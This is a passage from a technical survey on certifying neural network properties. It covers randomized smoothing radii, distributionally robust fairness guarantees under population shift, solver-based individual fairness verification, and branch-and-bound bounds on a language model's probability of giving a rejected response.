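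Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. If all n copies get the right label, the lower limit for p at a 0.1% risk is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 1,000 that is 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Increasing n to 10,000 raises the radius only to 1.60. The true p could be 1, which would make the true radius infinite, but no finite sample can establish that.

Users also need sampling to get the smoothed label, since it too is defined by an exact probability. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes an alternative in which networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change produce both the label and its certificate in a single run. The developer has to build and train such a network for the purpose, whereas smoothing works with any base classifier that copes with noise.

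The neuron-splitting verifier by Wang and Tsiotras deals with the probability that a network keeps its label under noise, which randomized smoothing also uses. An exact proof that this probability meets their required level of 0.95 would give a smoothing radius of 1.64σ with no sampling error. However, their experiments relied on sampling and used far less noise than smoothing needs.

### Other kinds of noise

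Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a more general treatment in 2020, which *CRFL* (2021) restates. Let ρ be the distribution of noisy copies before the attack and ν their distribution afterwards. An f-divergence measures how far apart the two are by averaging a convex function h of their density ratio:

D(ν ‖ ρ) = E_ρ[h(ν/ρ)].

With h(t) = t·ln t, this is the KL divergence. The verifier computes how large the divergence can become under the attacks to be covered. It then finds the smallest possible value of E_ν[s] over all distributions ν within that limit, where s scores the base classifier's answer. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) sets s to 1 for the right label, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for any other. If the smallest value is positive, none of these attacks can change the smoothed answer.

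This is a distributionally robust guarantee. Finding the minimum is a convex problem because the expected score is linear in the density ratio and the limit on the divergence defines a convex set. The score takes only three values, and the worst ν has a constant density ratio wherever the score is constant. The verifier therefore only has to find three density ratios, one for each value, even if the image has 150,000 dimensions.

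For two labels and Gaussian noise, the KL version can be solved by hand. A shift of length r produces a divergence of r²/(2σ²). To reduce the right label's probability from p to one half, ν needs a divergence of at least −½·ln(4p(1 − p)). The certified radius is therefore

σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p))).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this gives a radius of 0.51, compared with 0.64 from the direct proof. The radius is smaller because the KL limit allows many distributions besides shifted Gaussians. Using the convex function h(t) = max(t − β, 0) instead gives the exact radius when β is the density ratio at the flat boundary.

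The general form has the advantage of allowing noise that is not Gaussian or is added somewhere other than the image. *CRFL* adds noise to a model's weights to protect systems that many participants train together. A malicious participant may try to plant a backdoor, which changes the weights, and the certificate covers any change up to a certain size. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) defines smoothing for both inputs and weights.

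A smoothing certificate requires noise in whatever the attacker changes. Changing an image does not change a Bayesian network's distribution over weights, so random weights alone give no smoothing certificate against changed pixels. The 2025 majority-vote method adds noise to both the weights and the image, and derives its certificate from the divergence between their joint distributions before and after the image changes.

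## Fairness and error guarantees when the population changes

A guarantee certified for one population may not hold for another. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of income classifiers trained on 2014 data from US states. Using such a classifier on 2018 data can lower its accuracy and widen the gap between groups.

Suppose a developer has certified that a loss c, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, is low on average over a population P. To cover a later population Q that nobody has seen, the requirement becomes

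E_Q[c] ≤ t for every Q with dist(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

This is a distributionally robust guarantee, and ρ is its radius. What it covers depends on how the distance is defined.

### What each distance allows to change

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It equals the share of the population that would have to be replaced to turn P into Q. At a distance of 0.05, any 5% of the population can be replaced with any other people.

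The Hellinger distance H also runs from 0 to 1. For populations made up of categories with shares pᵢ and qᵢ,

H² = 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

The total variation distance lies between H² and √2·H, where H is the Hellinger distance, but which of the two distances is larger depends on the shift. If a group grows from 30% to 40% of applicants, the total variation distance is 0.10 and the Hellinger distance is 0.074. If a completely new kind of applicant makes up 1% of the population, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the Hellinger distance is 0.071.

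Neither distance reflects how different the new people are. If everyone earns $40,000 and then gets a one-dollar raise, the old and new populations have no incomes in common, so both distances are 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired members of P and Q, over all ways of pairing them. In the example, it is one dollar. A Wasserstein radius allows small changes to everyone or large changes to a few people. The Wasserstein distance requires a common scale for all the features, so someone must decide how many dollars of income count as much as a year of schooling.

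### From a distance to a bound

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, its certified average is at most 0.03, and the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.05. The two distributions then share at least 95% of their probability. The shared part contributes at most 0.03 to the new average, because it contributed at most 0.03 to the old one. The other 5% contributes at most 0.05, so the new average is at most 0.08. It can reach 0.08 if the classifier was right about everyone who left and is wrong about everyone who arrived.

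For a loss of 0 or 1, the Hellinger bound needs only two categories, right and wrong. If the error rate under P is p, the highest possible error rate q solves

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − ρ².

With p = 0.03 and ρ = 0.1, q is 0.096.

The Wasserstein worst case depends on how close each person is to a wrong decision, so the average loss is not enough to compute it. The standard tool is a dual formula, which replaces the search over populations with a search over one number, λ:

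max E_Q[c] = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λρ + E_P[max over z′ of (c(z′) − λ·d(z, z′))]}.

The inner maximum moves a person from z to the position z′ that does the most damage after subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of distance. The average distance moved is at most ρ, so adding λρ at least offsets the average penalty. Every λ therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact answer.

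Suppose a classifier gets three of 100 people wrong. Two others are at distance 0.5 from the nearest input it would get wrong, five are at distance 1, and the rest are much further away. A radius of 0.05 allows a total movement of 100 · 0.05 = 5. The worst shift moves the two nearest people and four of the next five, which brings the total to nine errors, a rate of 0.09. The dual formula with λ = 1 gives the same rate, 0.05 + (3 + 2 · 0.5)/100 = 0.09.

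For a neural network, a sound bound needs a distance for each person within which the network provably makes no error, such as a certified robustness radius. The hard part is finding these distances, which requires solving a pointwise verification problem for each person.

### Splitting the population into subgroups

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average loss on nearby populations with equal base rates, meaning every group has the same share of positive true outcomes. The paper uses such populations because demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold perfectly there.

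They divide people into subgroups by group and true outcome. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be a subgroup's old and new shares, and Hᵢ the Hellinger distance between its old and new members. The whole population stays within ρ exactly when

Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)(1 − Hᵢ²) ≥ 1 − ρ².

In the simpler of their two settings, called sensitive shifting, only the shares change. Every Hᵢ is then zero, and the average loss E in each subgroup stays fixed. Equal base rates mean that the share of people in group s with outcome y is a product, k_s·r_y. The task is to

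maximise Σ k_s r_y E_{s,y} subject to Σ√(p_{s,y} k_s r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where the k's and the r's each sum to one.

Suppose 10% of applicants are qualified women, 20% are unqualified women, 35% are qualified men and 35% are unqualified men. The classifier misclassifies 30% of qualified women, 5% of unqualified women and 10% of men, so its average error is 11%. Among populations with equal base rates within distance ρ = 0.1 of this one, the highest average error is 13.1%, in a population where about 37% of applicants are women and 54% of applicants are qualified. At ρ = 0.05 there is no certificate, because no population with equal base rates is that close.

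This problem is convex in the k's for fixed r's and in the r's for fixed k's, but not in both together, although Kang and colleagues call it convex. A standard solver is therefore not guaranteed to find the maximum. If a classifier fails only on qualified women and unqualified men, the average error peaks at two opposite extremes and dips between them. A solver that stops at the lower peak would return a bound that is too small. With two groups and two outcomes, there are only two free numbers, so a fine search over them avoids this problem.

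The harder setting, general shifting, also lets the members of each subgroup change. Kang and colleagues bound each subgroup's new loss using the mean and variance of its old loss. They then divide the range of possible subgroup shares into small cells and solve a convex problem in each, rounding the shares in the unfavourable direction. The amount of computation does not depend on the size of the network, because the method uses only statistics of the network's losses.

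They tested small networks on six data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit, and compared the certificates with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated populations. When only the shares changed, the certificates were close to the worst losses found. They were looser under general shifting. The random populations may not include the worst case, however.

The table shows their certified error rates on Adult, in percent. The "even" model is a hypothetical one with the same overall error as the trained model, 14.8%, but spread equally over the subgroups. The last column shows the result of applying the two-category Hellinger formula to that 14.8%.

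| ρ | Trained, shares change | Even, shares change | Trained, general shift | Even, general shift | Two-category formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 27.4 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 24.3 | 14.8 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 39.4 |
| 0.3 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 53.7 |
| 0.4 | 34.9 | 14.8 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| 0.5 | 39.7 | 14.8 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 80.8 |

When only the shares change, the certificate clearly separates the two models. Under general shifting it hardly separates them, and the elementary formula, which ignores subgroups and base rates, gives a tighter bound on the error in every row. Rounding in the cells probably loosens the certificate's bound more than the equal-base-rate condition tightens it.

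The certificate also limits an average over everyone, not a gap between groups. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most ε in every subgroup, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds are at most ε too. An overall error rate of ε does not guarantee this, because the errors may be concentrated in one subgroup.

### When only the mix of people changes

In *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) specify what may change in the population instead of setting a radius. They assume that the proportion of people with each value of one demographic attribute may change, while the distribution of people within each value stays the same.

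If the only proportions that change are those of the groups being compared, demographic parity is unaffected, since each group's selection rate stays the same. A change in another attribute can break parity. Suppose a classifier selects 60% of men and 20% of women in one racial group, and 40% of both in another. If each racial group is half men, both groups have a selection rate of 40%. If each becomes 80% men, the rates are 52% and 40%, and their ratio of 0.77 fails the four-fifths rule.

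The Shifty algorithm extends the Seldonian approach of testing a candidate model on held-out data. It weights each person in the test by their category's new share divided by its old share, with both shares measured among the people the requirement concerns. If the user knows only a range for each new share, Shifty searches the ranges for the combination of shares that gives the highest upper confidence bound on unfairness, and uses that bound in the test.

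Large weights make the test less precise. If a category grows from 5% to 50%, its members get a weight of 10 and everyone else gets 0.53. A sample of 10,000 is then about as informative as an unweighted sample of 1,900.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult dataset and the Brazilian student records. On Adult, they required fairness between Black and white people and changed the proportion of each sex. Shifty's models stayed fair after the shift, while those from earlier algorithms were sometimes unfair. With enough training data, Shifty's models were also as accurate as models trained without fairness guarantees.

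Outcome rates within a group can change as well. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds in 2019, before a disease became more common in one group. If the sick people in each group still resemble that group's earlier sick people, and the healthy people its earlier healthy people, the error rates in each group stay the same. Equalized odds then carries over exactly, but demographic parity may not. Suppose 20% of each group is sick and the model flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy people in both groups, so it flags 24% of each group. If the disease rate in one group doubles, the model flags 38% of that group and still 24% of the other.

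Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, start from the overall selection rate. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population and the groups' selection rates are r₀ and r₁, the overall rate is

r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap. If the two groups' rates are 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1. The method combines classifiers trained on differently weighted data to keep the overall rate near a chosen target across a range of π.

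They also argue that a general ball around P is unsuitable for demographic shifts. If group 1 makes up 30% of the training data, a ball measured by KL divergence needs a radius of 0.79 to include every mix from 10% to 90%. That ball also contains populations whose members have changed in ways unrelated to demographics, so an error rate of 3% could rise to about 41%. If only the mix can change, and the 3% is an average of 2% in one group and 5.3% in the other, the error rate cannot exceed 5.3%.

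The narrower guarantee no longer holds when the people within a group change too. Taturyan and colleagues trained on Californian data and tested on 11 other states. Their method kept the selection rate closer to the target than competing methods did, but the rate still varied with the racial mix. They attribute this to differences between states that their assumption excludes.

### When the groups keep their size but their members change

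Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, make the opposite assumption. They use a Wasserstein distance with an infinite cost for changing anyone's group or true outcome, so the shares stay fixed and only the other features move. If each person can move by at most ρ, the gap between two groups' selection rates is at most

present gap + Pr(within ρ of the decision boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

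Suppose 2% of the population lies that close to the boundary. The bound divides this figure by the smaller group's share of the population, because everyone near the boundary might belong to that group. It therefore adds 4 percentage points to the gap if the two groups are the same size, but 20 points if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population. Ehyaei and colleagues also give an exact formula that counts the people near the boundary separately in each group.

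Small groups are just as vulnerable under total variation. If 5% of the population is replaced, all the replacements could be in one group. The selection rate could then change by up to 10 points in a group that makes up half the population, and by up to 50 points in a group that makes up a tenth. A group that makes up 5% could be replaced entirely, so nothing can be guaranteed about its rate. Equal opportunity is even harder to guarantee because it concerns only a group's qualified members. If 30% of the group that makes up a tenth is qualified, those members are only 3% of the population, so all of them could be replaced.

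Sampling error adds to the problem, since small groups have fewer people in the data. Ehyaei and colleagues allow for this by enlarging the radius by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. In one experiment, they trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 home-equity credit records. The worst-case gap computed from each sample, with a radius of 0.01, usually exceeded the gap on the full data set. For neural networks, their algorithm estimates distances to the decision boundary with Newton's method, which can converge to a boundary point that isn't the nearest. The estimated distance is then too large, so the bound may be too low.

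Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, use a Wasserstein ball for a different requirement. They measure how much the network's output can change between each person and anyone similar, and bound its average for every population in the ball. Finding the worst population exactly is NP-hard, so they enlarge the region of similar people around each person, use bound propagation to bound the change in output there, and search for the most damaging way to divide the permitted movement among people. The result is a valid upper bound only if this search finds the global maximum. They rely on quasi-convex optimisation for that, but a sum of increasing functions can have several local maxima when the total movement is limited.

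In experiments on US census data with a radius of 0.1, the bound depended heavily on how the network was trained. On the income task, a network trained without the protected attribute had a bound of 1.000, which guarantees nothing. Training against the upper bound reduced it to 0.042 but lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. For health insurance coverage, the bound fell from 1.000 to 0.071 and accuracy from 72.1% to 68.1%.

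### Who chooses the radius?

A certificate for a radius of 0.1 is of little use without some idea of how far the population will shift. Choosing the radius after seeing the results is worse, because a developer can always pick one small enough to pass.

One way to choose the radius is to estimate it from past shifts. Wicker and colleagues computed Wasserstein distances between the populations of different states and got radii of 0.15 for predicting employment and 0.4 for predicting insurance coverage. This bases the radius on real data, but a future change may be larger than any difference between today's states. A realistic radius may also be too large for the verifier to give useful bounds. For one small network, the upper and lower bounds differed by almost a factor of ten at a radius of 0.2.

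A developer can also report the largest radius at which the requirement still holds. If the certified error rate is 3% and the limit is 10%, the total variation bound guarantees the limit until 7% of the population has been replaced. For the trained Adult model, when only the subgroup shares change, a limit of 25% is certified at a Hellinger distance of 0.2 but not at 0.3. Users can then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

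Giguere and colleagues' ranges are easier to judge than either kind of radius. An employer may not know whether a Hellinger distance of 0.2 is realistic, but can say that women will make up between 40% and 60% of applicants and check this against next year's applications. The employer cannot tell from those counts whether the women who apply still resemble the women in the training data.

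## Equal treatment of similar individuals, a requirement that is not an average

Most of the fairness requirements above compare rates between groups. Individual fairness compares people two at a time and requires that similar people get similar results. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, stated it for a classifier that gives each person x a probability M(x) of a favourable decision. For every pair of people x and y,

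|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use two thresholds instead: the outputs for any two people within distance ε must differ by at most δ.

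A narrower requirement needs no distance. It represents a person as (p, n), where p is a protected attribute such as sex and n is everything else. Changing only p must not change the decision, so f(p, n) = f(p′, n) for all p, p′ and n. Some papers call this dependency fairness, and others call it causal or counterfactual fairness. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) also defines a "relaxed" version in which other attributes may differ slightly, for example ages by five years. This version is stricter despite its name, because it covers more pairs.

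### Why one average cannot express it

Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. One classifier selects the qualified applicants of both sexes, and another selects the qualified men and the unqualified women. Both select 50% of each sex, so both satisfy demographic parity. But the second classifier treats every man differently from a woman who matches him in everything except sex.

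A different average would rule out this classifier, but no single bound can rule out all such cases. Suppose a woman and a man differ only in sex, and the decisions about everyone else are fixed. A constraint on one average adds up a score for each decision. The woman contributes a₁ if approved and a₀ if rejected, and the man contributes b₁ or b₀. If the constraint allows approving both and also allows rejecting both, then a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀ are both within the limit. The two unequal treatments contribute a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁. These two sums have the same total as the first two, so they cannot both exceed the limit, and the constraint allows at least one of the unequal treatments.

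A single expected-value bound can guarantee equal treatment only by fixing the decision, for example by requiring that everyone be approved. Two bounds would be enough for one pair of people, but every other pair would need its own bounds.

### Two copies of the network in one query

A robustness verifier starts from one given input and checks its surroundings. For individual fairness both people are unknown, so the verifier needs two copies of the network. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, build them into a single network with the input (p, n, p′). If the original first layer computes W_P·p + W_N·n + b, the paired network computes

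W_P·p + W_N·n + b and W_P·p′ + W_N·n + b.

The paired network then runs the remaining layers separately on each result and outputs 1 if the two labels differ. The original network violates the narrow requirement exactly when the paired network outputs 1 for some valid input with p ≠ p′. A solver can search for such an input.

A small hiring network from Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, shows what the solver looks for. Let s be an interview score from 1 to 5, e the years of experience from 0 to 5, and m equal to 0 for women and 1 for men. The network hires an applicant if

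0.2·(2s + 0.5m + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7m + 0.4e) > 0.

The network outputs 0.12 for a woman with s = 1 and e = 3, so it hires her, but it outputs −0.48 for a man with the same score and experience, so it rejects him. This pair is enough to show that the network violates the requirement.

Bounding the two copies separately ignores that they share most of their inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also bound the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies. For example, if a neuron's input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, its ReLU output also differs by at most 0.1, however wide the range of either value. When the bounds are inconclusive, their method splits the problem into cases by whether such a difference is positive or negative. They tested it on 817 robustness problems and not on fairness,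 but the narrow requirement has the same two-copy structure.

### What the solvers settled

Fairify, a tool by Biswas and Rajan, divides the input space into hundreds or thousands of boxes. In each box, it removes the neurons it can prove inactive, then gives the solver 100 seconds to find an unfair pair or prove that none exists. If the solver runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and tries again. This second removal can change the network's outputs, so a certificate obtained this way covers only the pruned network, which the developer would have to deploy instead of the original.

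Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks, each with at most 318 neurons, trained on the Adult and German credit data and on a Portuguese bank's marketing records. Without pruning, the solver reached an answer for only one of them in 30 hours. Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, explores the paired network by concolic testing. It runs the network on a concrete input, records which neurons were active, and uses a solver to find an input that would activate a different combination.

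| Test | Networks | Violation found | Certified fair | Unsettled | Time allowed or used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify, first run | 25 | 19 | 0 | 6 | 30 minutes |
| Fairify, second run on the unsettled networks | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 60 minutes |
| PyFair, several protected attributes at once | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 | Up to 11 hours |
| PyFair, networks altered to ignore age | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 30 minutes |

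Biswas and Rajan describe 19 networks as verified in the first run, but the tool had found a violation in every one of them. One German credit network was fair in 199 of its 201 boxes but failed because of the other two.

Huang and colleagues made the five networks in the last row fair by setting all the weights from the age input to zero. Anyone can verify that they are fair by reading the weights in the first layer, but PyFair ran out of time on three of them and needed 1,798 seconds of its 1,800-second limit on a network with nine hidden neurons.

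They also ran PyCT, the tool PyFair is based on, which checks one person at a time. PyCT found violations in 23 of the 25 networks, while Fairify found them in 19. PyCT had an advantage in this comparison because it ran 30 processes in parallel for up to 17 hours on a single network.

Violations that exist somewhere in the input space can be very rare among real people. For four of the bank networks, Huang and colleagues drew 100 people from the data in each of 100 rounds, changed their ages at random and never saw a decision change, but Fairify and PyCT both found violations in all four. Retraining one Adult network on unfair examples cut its sampled violation rate from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but PyFair still found a violation in each retrained version. One of Fairify's counterexamples on Adult is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, and a pointwise requirement gives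 such a pair the same weight as any other.

### Measuring the share of people treated alike

Kim and colleagues' tool FairQuant computes how much of the input space satisfies the narrow requirement. It takes a box of values for the unprotected attributes and runs bound propagation twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. If both output ranges are positive or both are negative, everyone in the box gets the same decision as their counterpart. If one range is positive and the other negative, everyone gets a different decision from their counterpart. Otherwise FairQuant splits the box.

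The small hiring network has 30 combinations of interview score and experience. FairQuant proves equal treatment for the 12 with a score of 4 or 5, then for the 6 with a score of 3, or 60% of the combinations in all. Checking the remaining 12 by hand shows that 6 are treated equally and 6 are not, so the true share with equal treatment is 80%.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven others trained on COMPAS, the largest with 10,000 hidden neurons. FairQuant found violations in all 32, while Fairify found them in 20. The table shows a selection of the results, with shares of the input space in percent.

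| Network | Hidden neurons | Proved alike | Proved different | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit 5, age | 124 | 99.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 second |
| COMPAS 7, race | 10,000 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 101 seconds |
| Bank 4, age | 300 | 87.0 | 0 | 13.0 | 71 seconds |
| German credit 3, age | 9 | 58.4 | 0 | 41.6 | 7 seconds |
| Adult 5, sex | 128 | 19.1 | 0 | 80.9 | 4 minutes |

The low figure for Adult 5 does not mean that the network treats most people unfairly, because FairQuant stops splitting a sufficiently small box once it finds one counterexample and counts the whole box as undecided. The shares also assume every combination of attributes is equally likely, although Kim and colleagues note that other distributions are possible. *NNV3* (2026) instead certifies individual records from Adult. For two small networks, it proved that changing only the sensitive attribute leaves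 the decision unchanged for 87% to 89% of the records, in under a second each.

### Pairs as inputs to one network

FairQuant's share is an average over pairs. If someone specifies a distribution over triples (p, n, p′), the paired network turns the narrow requirement into an ordinary expected-value constraint:

E[1{f(p, n) ≠ f(p′, n)}] ≤ ε.

With the 30 combinations equally likely, the hiring network's average is 0.2.

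Berrada and colleagues use the same device for a requirement on calibration: more noise in an image should make the network less certain on average. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where the qᵢ are the label probabilities. Entropy is 0.69 when two labels have probability 0.5 each, and 0.33 when they have 0.9 and 0.1. For an image x, the paired network takes two noise patterns a and b and returns the outputs for x + a and x + b. The requirement is

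E[H(softmax(φ(x + b))) − H(softmax(φ(x + a)))] ≤ 0

whenever the noise a has at least as much variance as b in every pixel. All the noise averages zero, so its variance is simply the average of its square. The condition on the variances is therefore linear in the two distributions, like the average itself.

As written, the condition is stricter than its purpose requires. If two kinds of noise have equal variance, each has at least as much variance as the other, so the condition requires their expected entropies to be exactly equal. For example, noise that always shifts a pixel by 0.01 up or down has the same variance as noise that shifts it by 0.1 one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves it unchanged, but a real network would hardly ever have the same average entropy under both. Comparing only noise of one shape, such as Gaussian noise of different strengths, would avoid this problem, as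 would allowing a small tolerance.

Averaging also lets opposite errors cancel. Suppose a network gives its top label 90% probability under weak noise. Under strong noise, it gives 50% for half of the images and 99% for the other half. The average entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.37, so the network passes, although it became more confident on half of the images. A fairness constraint that limits the average of f(0, n) − f(1, n) can fail in the same way, because favouring women in some cases offsets favouring men in others. Averaging the absolute difference, or the indicator in the constraint above, prevents cancellation but still allows rare cases of unequal treatment.

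### Converting one guarantee into the other

A pointwise guarantee on most of the inputs gives a bound on the average. Suppose a score c is never above 1, and a verifier has proved c ≤ a on a set with probability at least 1 − δ. The inputs in the set contribute at most a each and the others at most 1, so

E[c] ≤ (1 − δ)a + δ.

For scores between 0 and 1, if changing only a person's sex changes their score by at most 0.05 for 99% of the population, the average change is at most 0.0595.

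In the other direction, Markov's inequality turns an average into a limit on how often a score is large. If c is never negative, then c is at least s·1{c ≥ s} for any positive s. Taking averages of both sides and dividing by s gives

Pr[c ≥ s] ≤ E[c]/s.

An average gap of 0.001 therefore means that the probability of a gap of 0.5 or more is at most 0.002. This bound cannot be tightened without more information, because the gap could be exactly 0.5 for 0.2% of people and zero for everyone else. The bound also cannot be used to identify the people with large gaps.

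If there are finitely many pairs, a low enough average disagreement rate rules out violations. With 30 equally likely pairs, a rate below 1/30 must be zero. But according to Kim and colleagues, the German credit inputs can describe more than 435 trillion people, so with two values of the protected attribute, the rate would have to be below about 5 in 10¹⁵.

For continuous inputs, an average gives a pointwise bound only if the score changes slowly and no region is too improbable. Let the unprotected attributes be k numbers between 0 and 1 with a probability density of at least ρ everywhere. Let g be the gap between the two copies' scores, and suppose that g changes by at most L·t when no attribute changes by more than t. If g equals h at some point, with h at most L, then g is at least s wherever every attribute is within (h − s)/L of that point. Even in a corner of the input space, this region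 has probability at least ρ((h − s)/L)ᵏ. The average of g is the integral of Pr[g ≥ s] over s, so

E[g] ≥ ρ·hᵏ⁺¹ / ((k + 1)Lᵏ),

which rearranges to

h ≤ ((k + 1)·Lᵏ·E[g]/ρ)^(1/(k+1)).

With L = ρ = 1 and an average gap of 0.001, the largest possible gap is 0.045 for one attribute, 0.43 for five and 0.72 for twelve, the number of unprotected attributes in Adult. For 784 pixels it is 0.9997, which is practically no guarantee. To rule out a gap above 0.5 with twelve attributes, the average would have to be below about 0.00001. Where there are very few people, as with the 89-year-olds, ρ is close to zero and the average gives no useful bound.

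A guarantee for every pair of individuals also limits the gap in selection rates between groups. If each woman is matched with a man, the gap is the average of M(x) − M(y) over the matched pairs. Under Dwork and colleagues' condition, it is therefore at most D, the average distance d within those pairs. The smallest D that any matching can achieve is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that when d is a proper metric, some classifier meets their condition and has a gap equal to this distance.

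### What each kind of guarantee misses

A developer can satisfy the narrow requirement by withholding the protected attribute from the classifier. The inputs for the two copies are then identical, so the decisions must be the same. But other attributes can serve as proxies for the withheld one. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another live in a certain district, and a lender rejects everyone who lives there and approves everyone else. The lender approves 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, even though no pair that differs only in group membership gets different decisions.

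Dwork and colleagues' broader condition can forbid such a rule. If d is small for two people with the same credit history, wherever they live, the lender cannot approve one and reject the other. Someone must choose d, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could impose d or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public. Benussi and colleagues learn distances from data, which is more practical, but a distance learned from biased records may reproduce the bias.

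Ignoring constraints between features can produce false reports of unfairness even when the classifier uses the protected attribute. Cooper and Bousdira give the example of a bonus rule with separate yes-or-no inputs for "male" and "female". The rule pays anyone who met their goals and is either male or female. Changing only "male" from yes to no for a man who met his goals makes him neither, so he loses the bonus. A solver would report a violation unless it were given the constraint that exactly one of the two inputs must be yes.

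In another of their examples, only women may take a three-month parental leave. Suppose an employer refuses a bonus to every woman. No man has the same attributes as a woman who has taken the leave, so changing only her sex gives no valid comparison. Cooper and Bousdira still call this refusal unfair, because its only explanation is her sex. If the employer instead refused everyone who had taken the leave, the refusals would pass the narrow test, although everyone refused would be a woman. They would not count as unfair under Cooper and Bousdira's definition either, unless leave were a protected feature, because having taken the leave is enough to explain each refusal.

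Equal group rates can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but takes less care to invite the best ones. An employer can also harm people unintentionally by ignoring group membership. If the most talented students in one group study engineering and those in another study finance, an employer that recruits only finance students may miss the first group's best candidates even while selecting both groups at equal rates.

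Treating similar people alike does not protect a group whose members mostly differ from everyone else. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the population. Nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, and so does an equal number of people from the majority. An advertiser who shows a hostile message to everyone with a low score treats similar people identically, but drives away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring equal group rates and similar treatment within each group, and relaxing the similar-treatment condition only for pairs from different groups.

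## The probability that a language model gives a bad response

A language model is a classifier whose input is a text and whose labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. There may be 150,000 of these labels. In each run of the network, called a forward pass, the softmax gives every token a probability. To write a response, the system draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

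The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 after the first, the pair has probability 0.3. Now suppose someone fixes a checker, a program that accepts or rejects any complete response y. The requirement that responses to a given prompt usually pass is then an expected-value constraint:

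τ − E[1{the checker accepts y}] ≤ 0,

where τ is the smallest acceptable probability. The prompt is fixed, so the average runs only over the model's own random draws. Computing it exactly would mean checking every possible response, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens.

### Bounds from a tree of partial responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that computes guaranteed bounds on this probability without checking every response. The verifier builds a tree whose root is the empty response. It uses each forward pass to extend one unfinished response, adding a branch for every token that could follow, along with that token's exact probability. When a branch reaches the end marker, the checker accepts or rejects the completed response.

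The lower bound is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. If branches with total probability 0.6 satisfy the requirement, branches with total probability 0.3 violate it and the remaining 0.1 is unexplored, the bounds are 0.6 and 0.7. They are valid at every stage because every response the model could give lies in exactly one branch. This is branch and bound, like the splitting of input boxes for the collision-avoidance networks. But BEAVER reads the probability of each branch directly from the model, so it needs no bound propagation, and a larger network only makes each forward pass take more computation.

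BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch next, and stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for a command to list the files in a folder. The checker rejects any response containing risky commands such as "rm", which deletes files, or "chmod", which changes permissions. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12 and "chmod" 0.05, with the rest going to "cat" and an empty response. Expanding "ls" splits its 0.60 into "ls -la" (0.36), "ls" on its own (0.18) and "ls -R" (0.06). With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight forward passes. By then the checker has accepted responses with a total probability of 0.58 and rejected one with probability 0.09, so the probability that the model gives an acceptable response is between 0.58 and 0.91.

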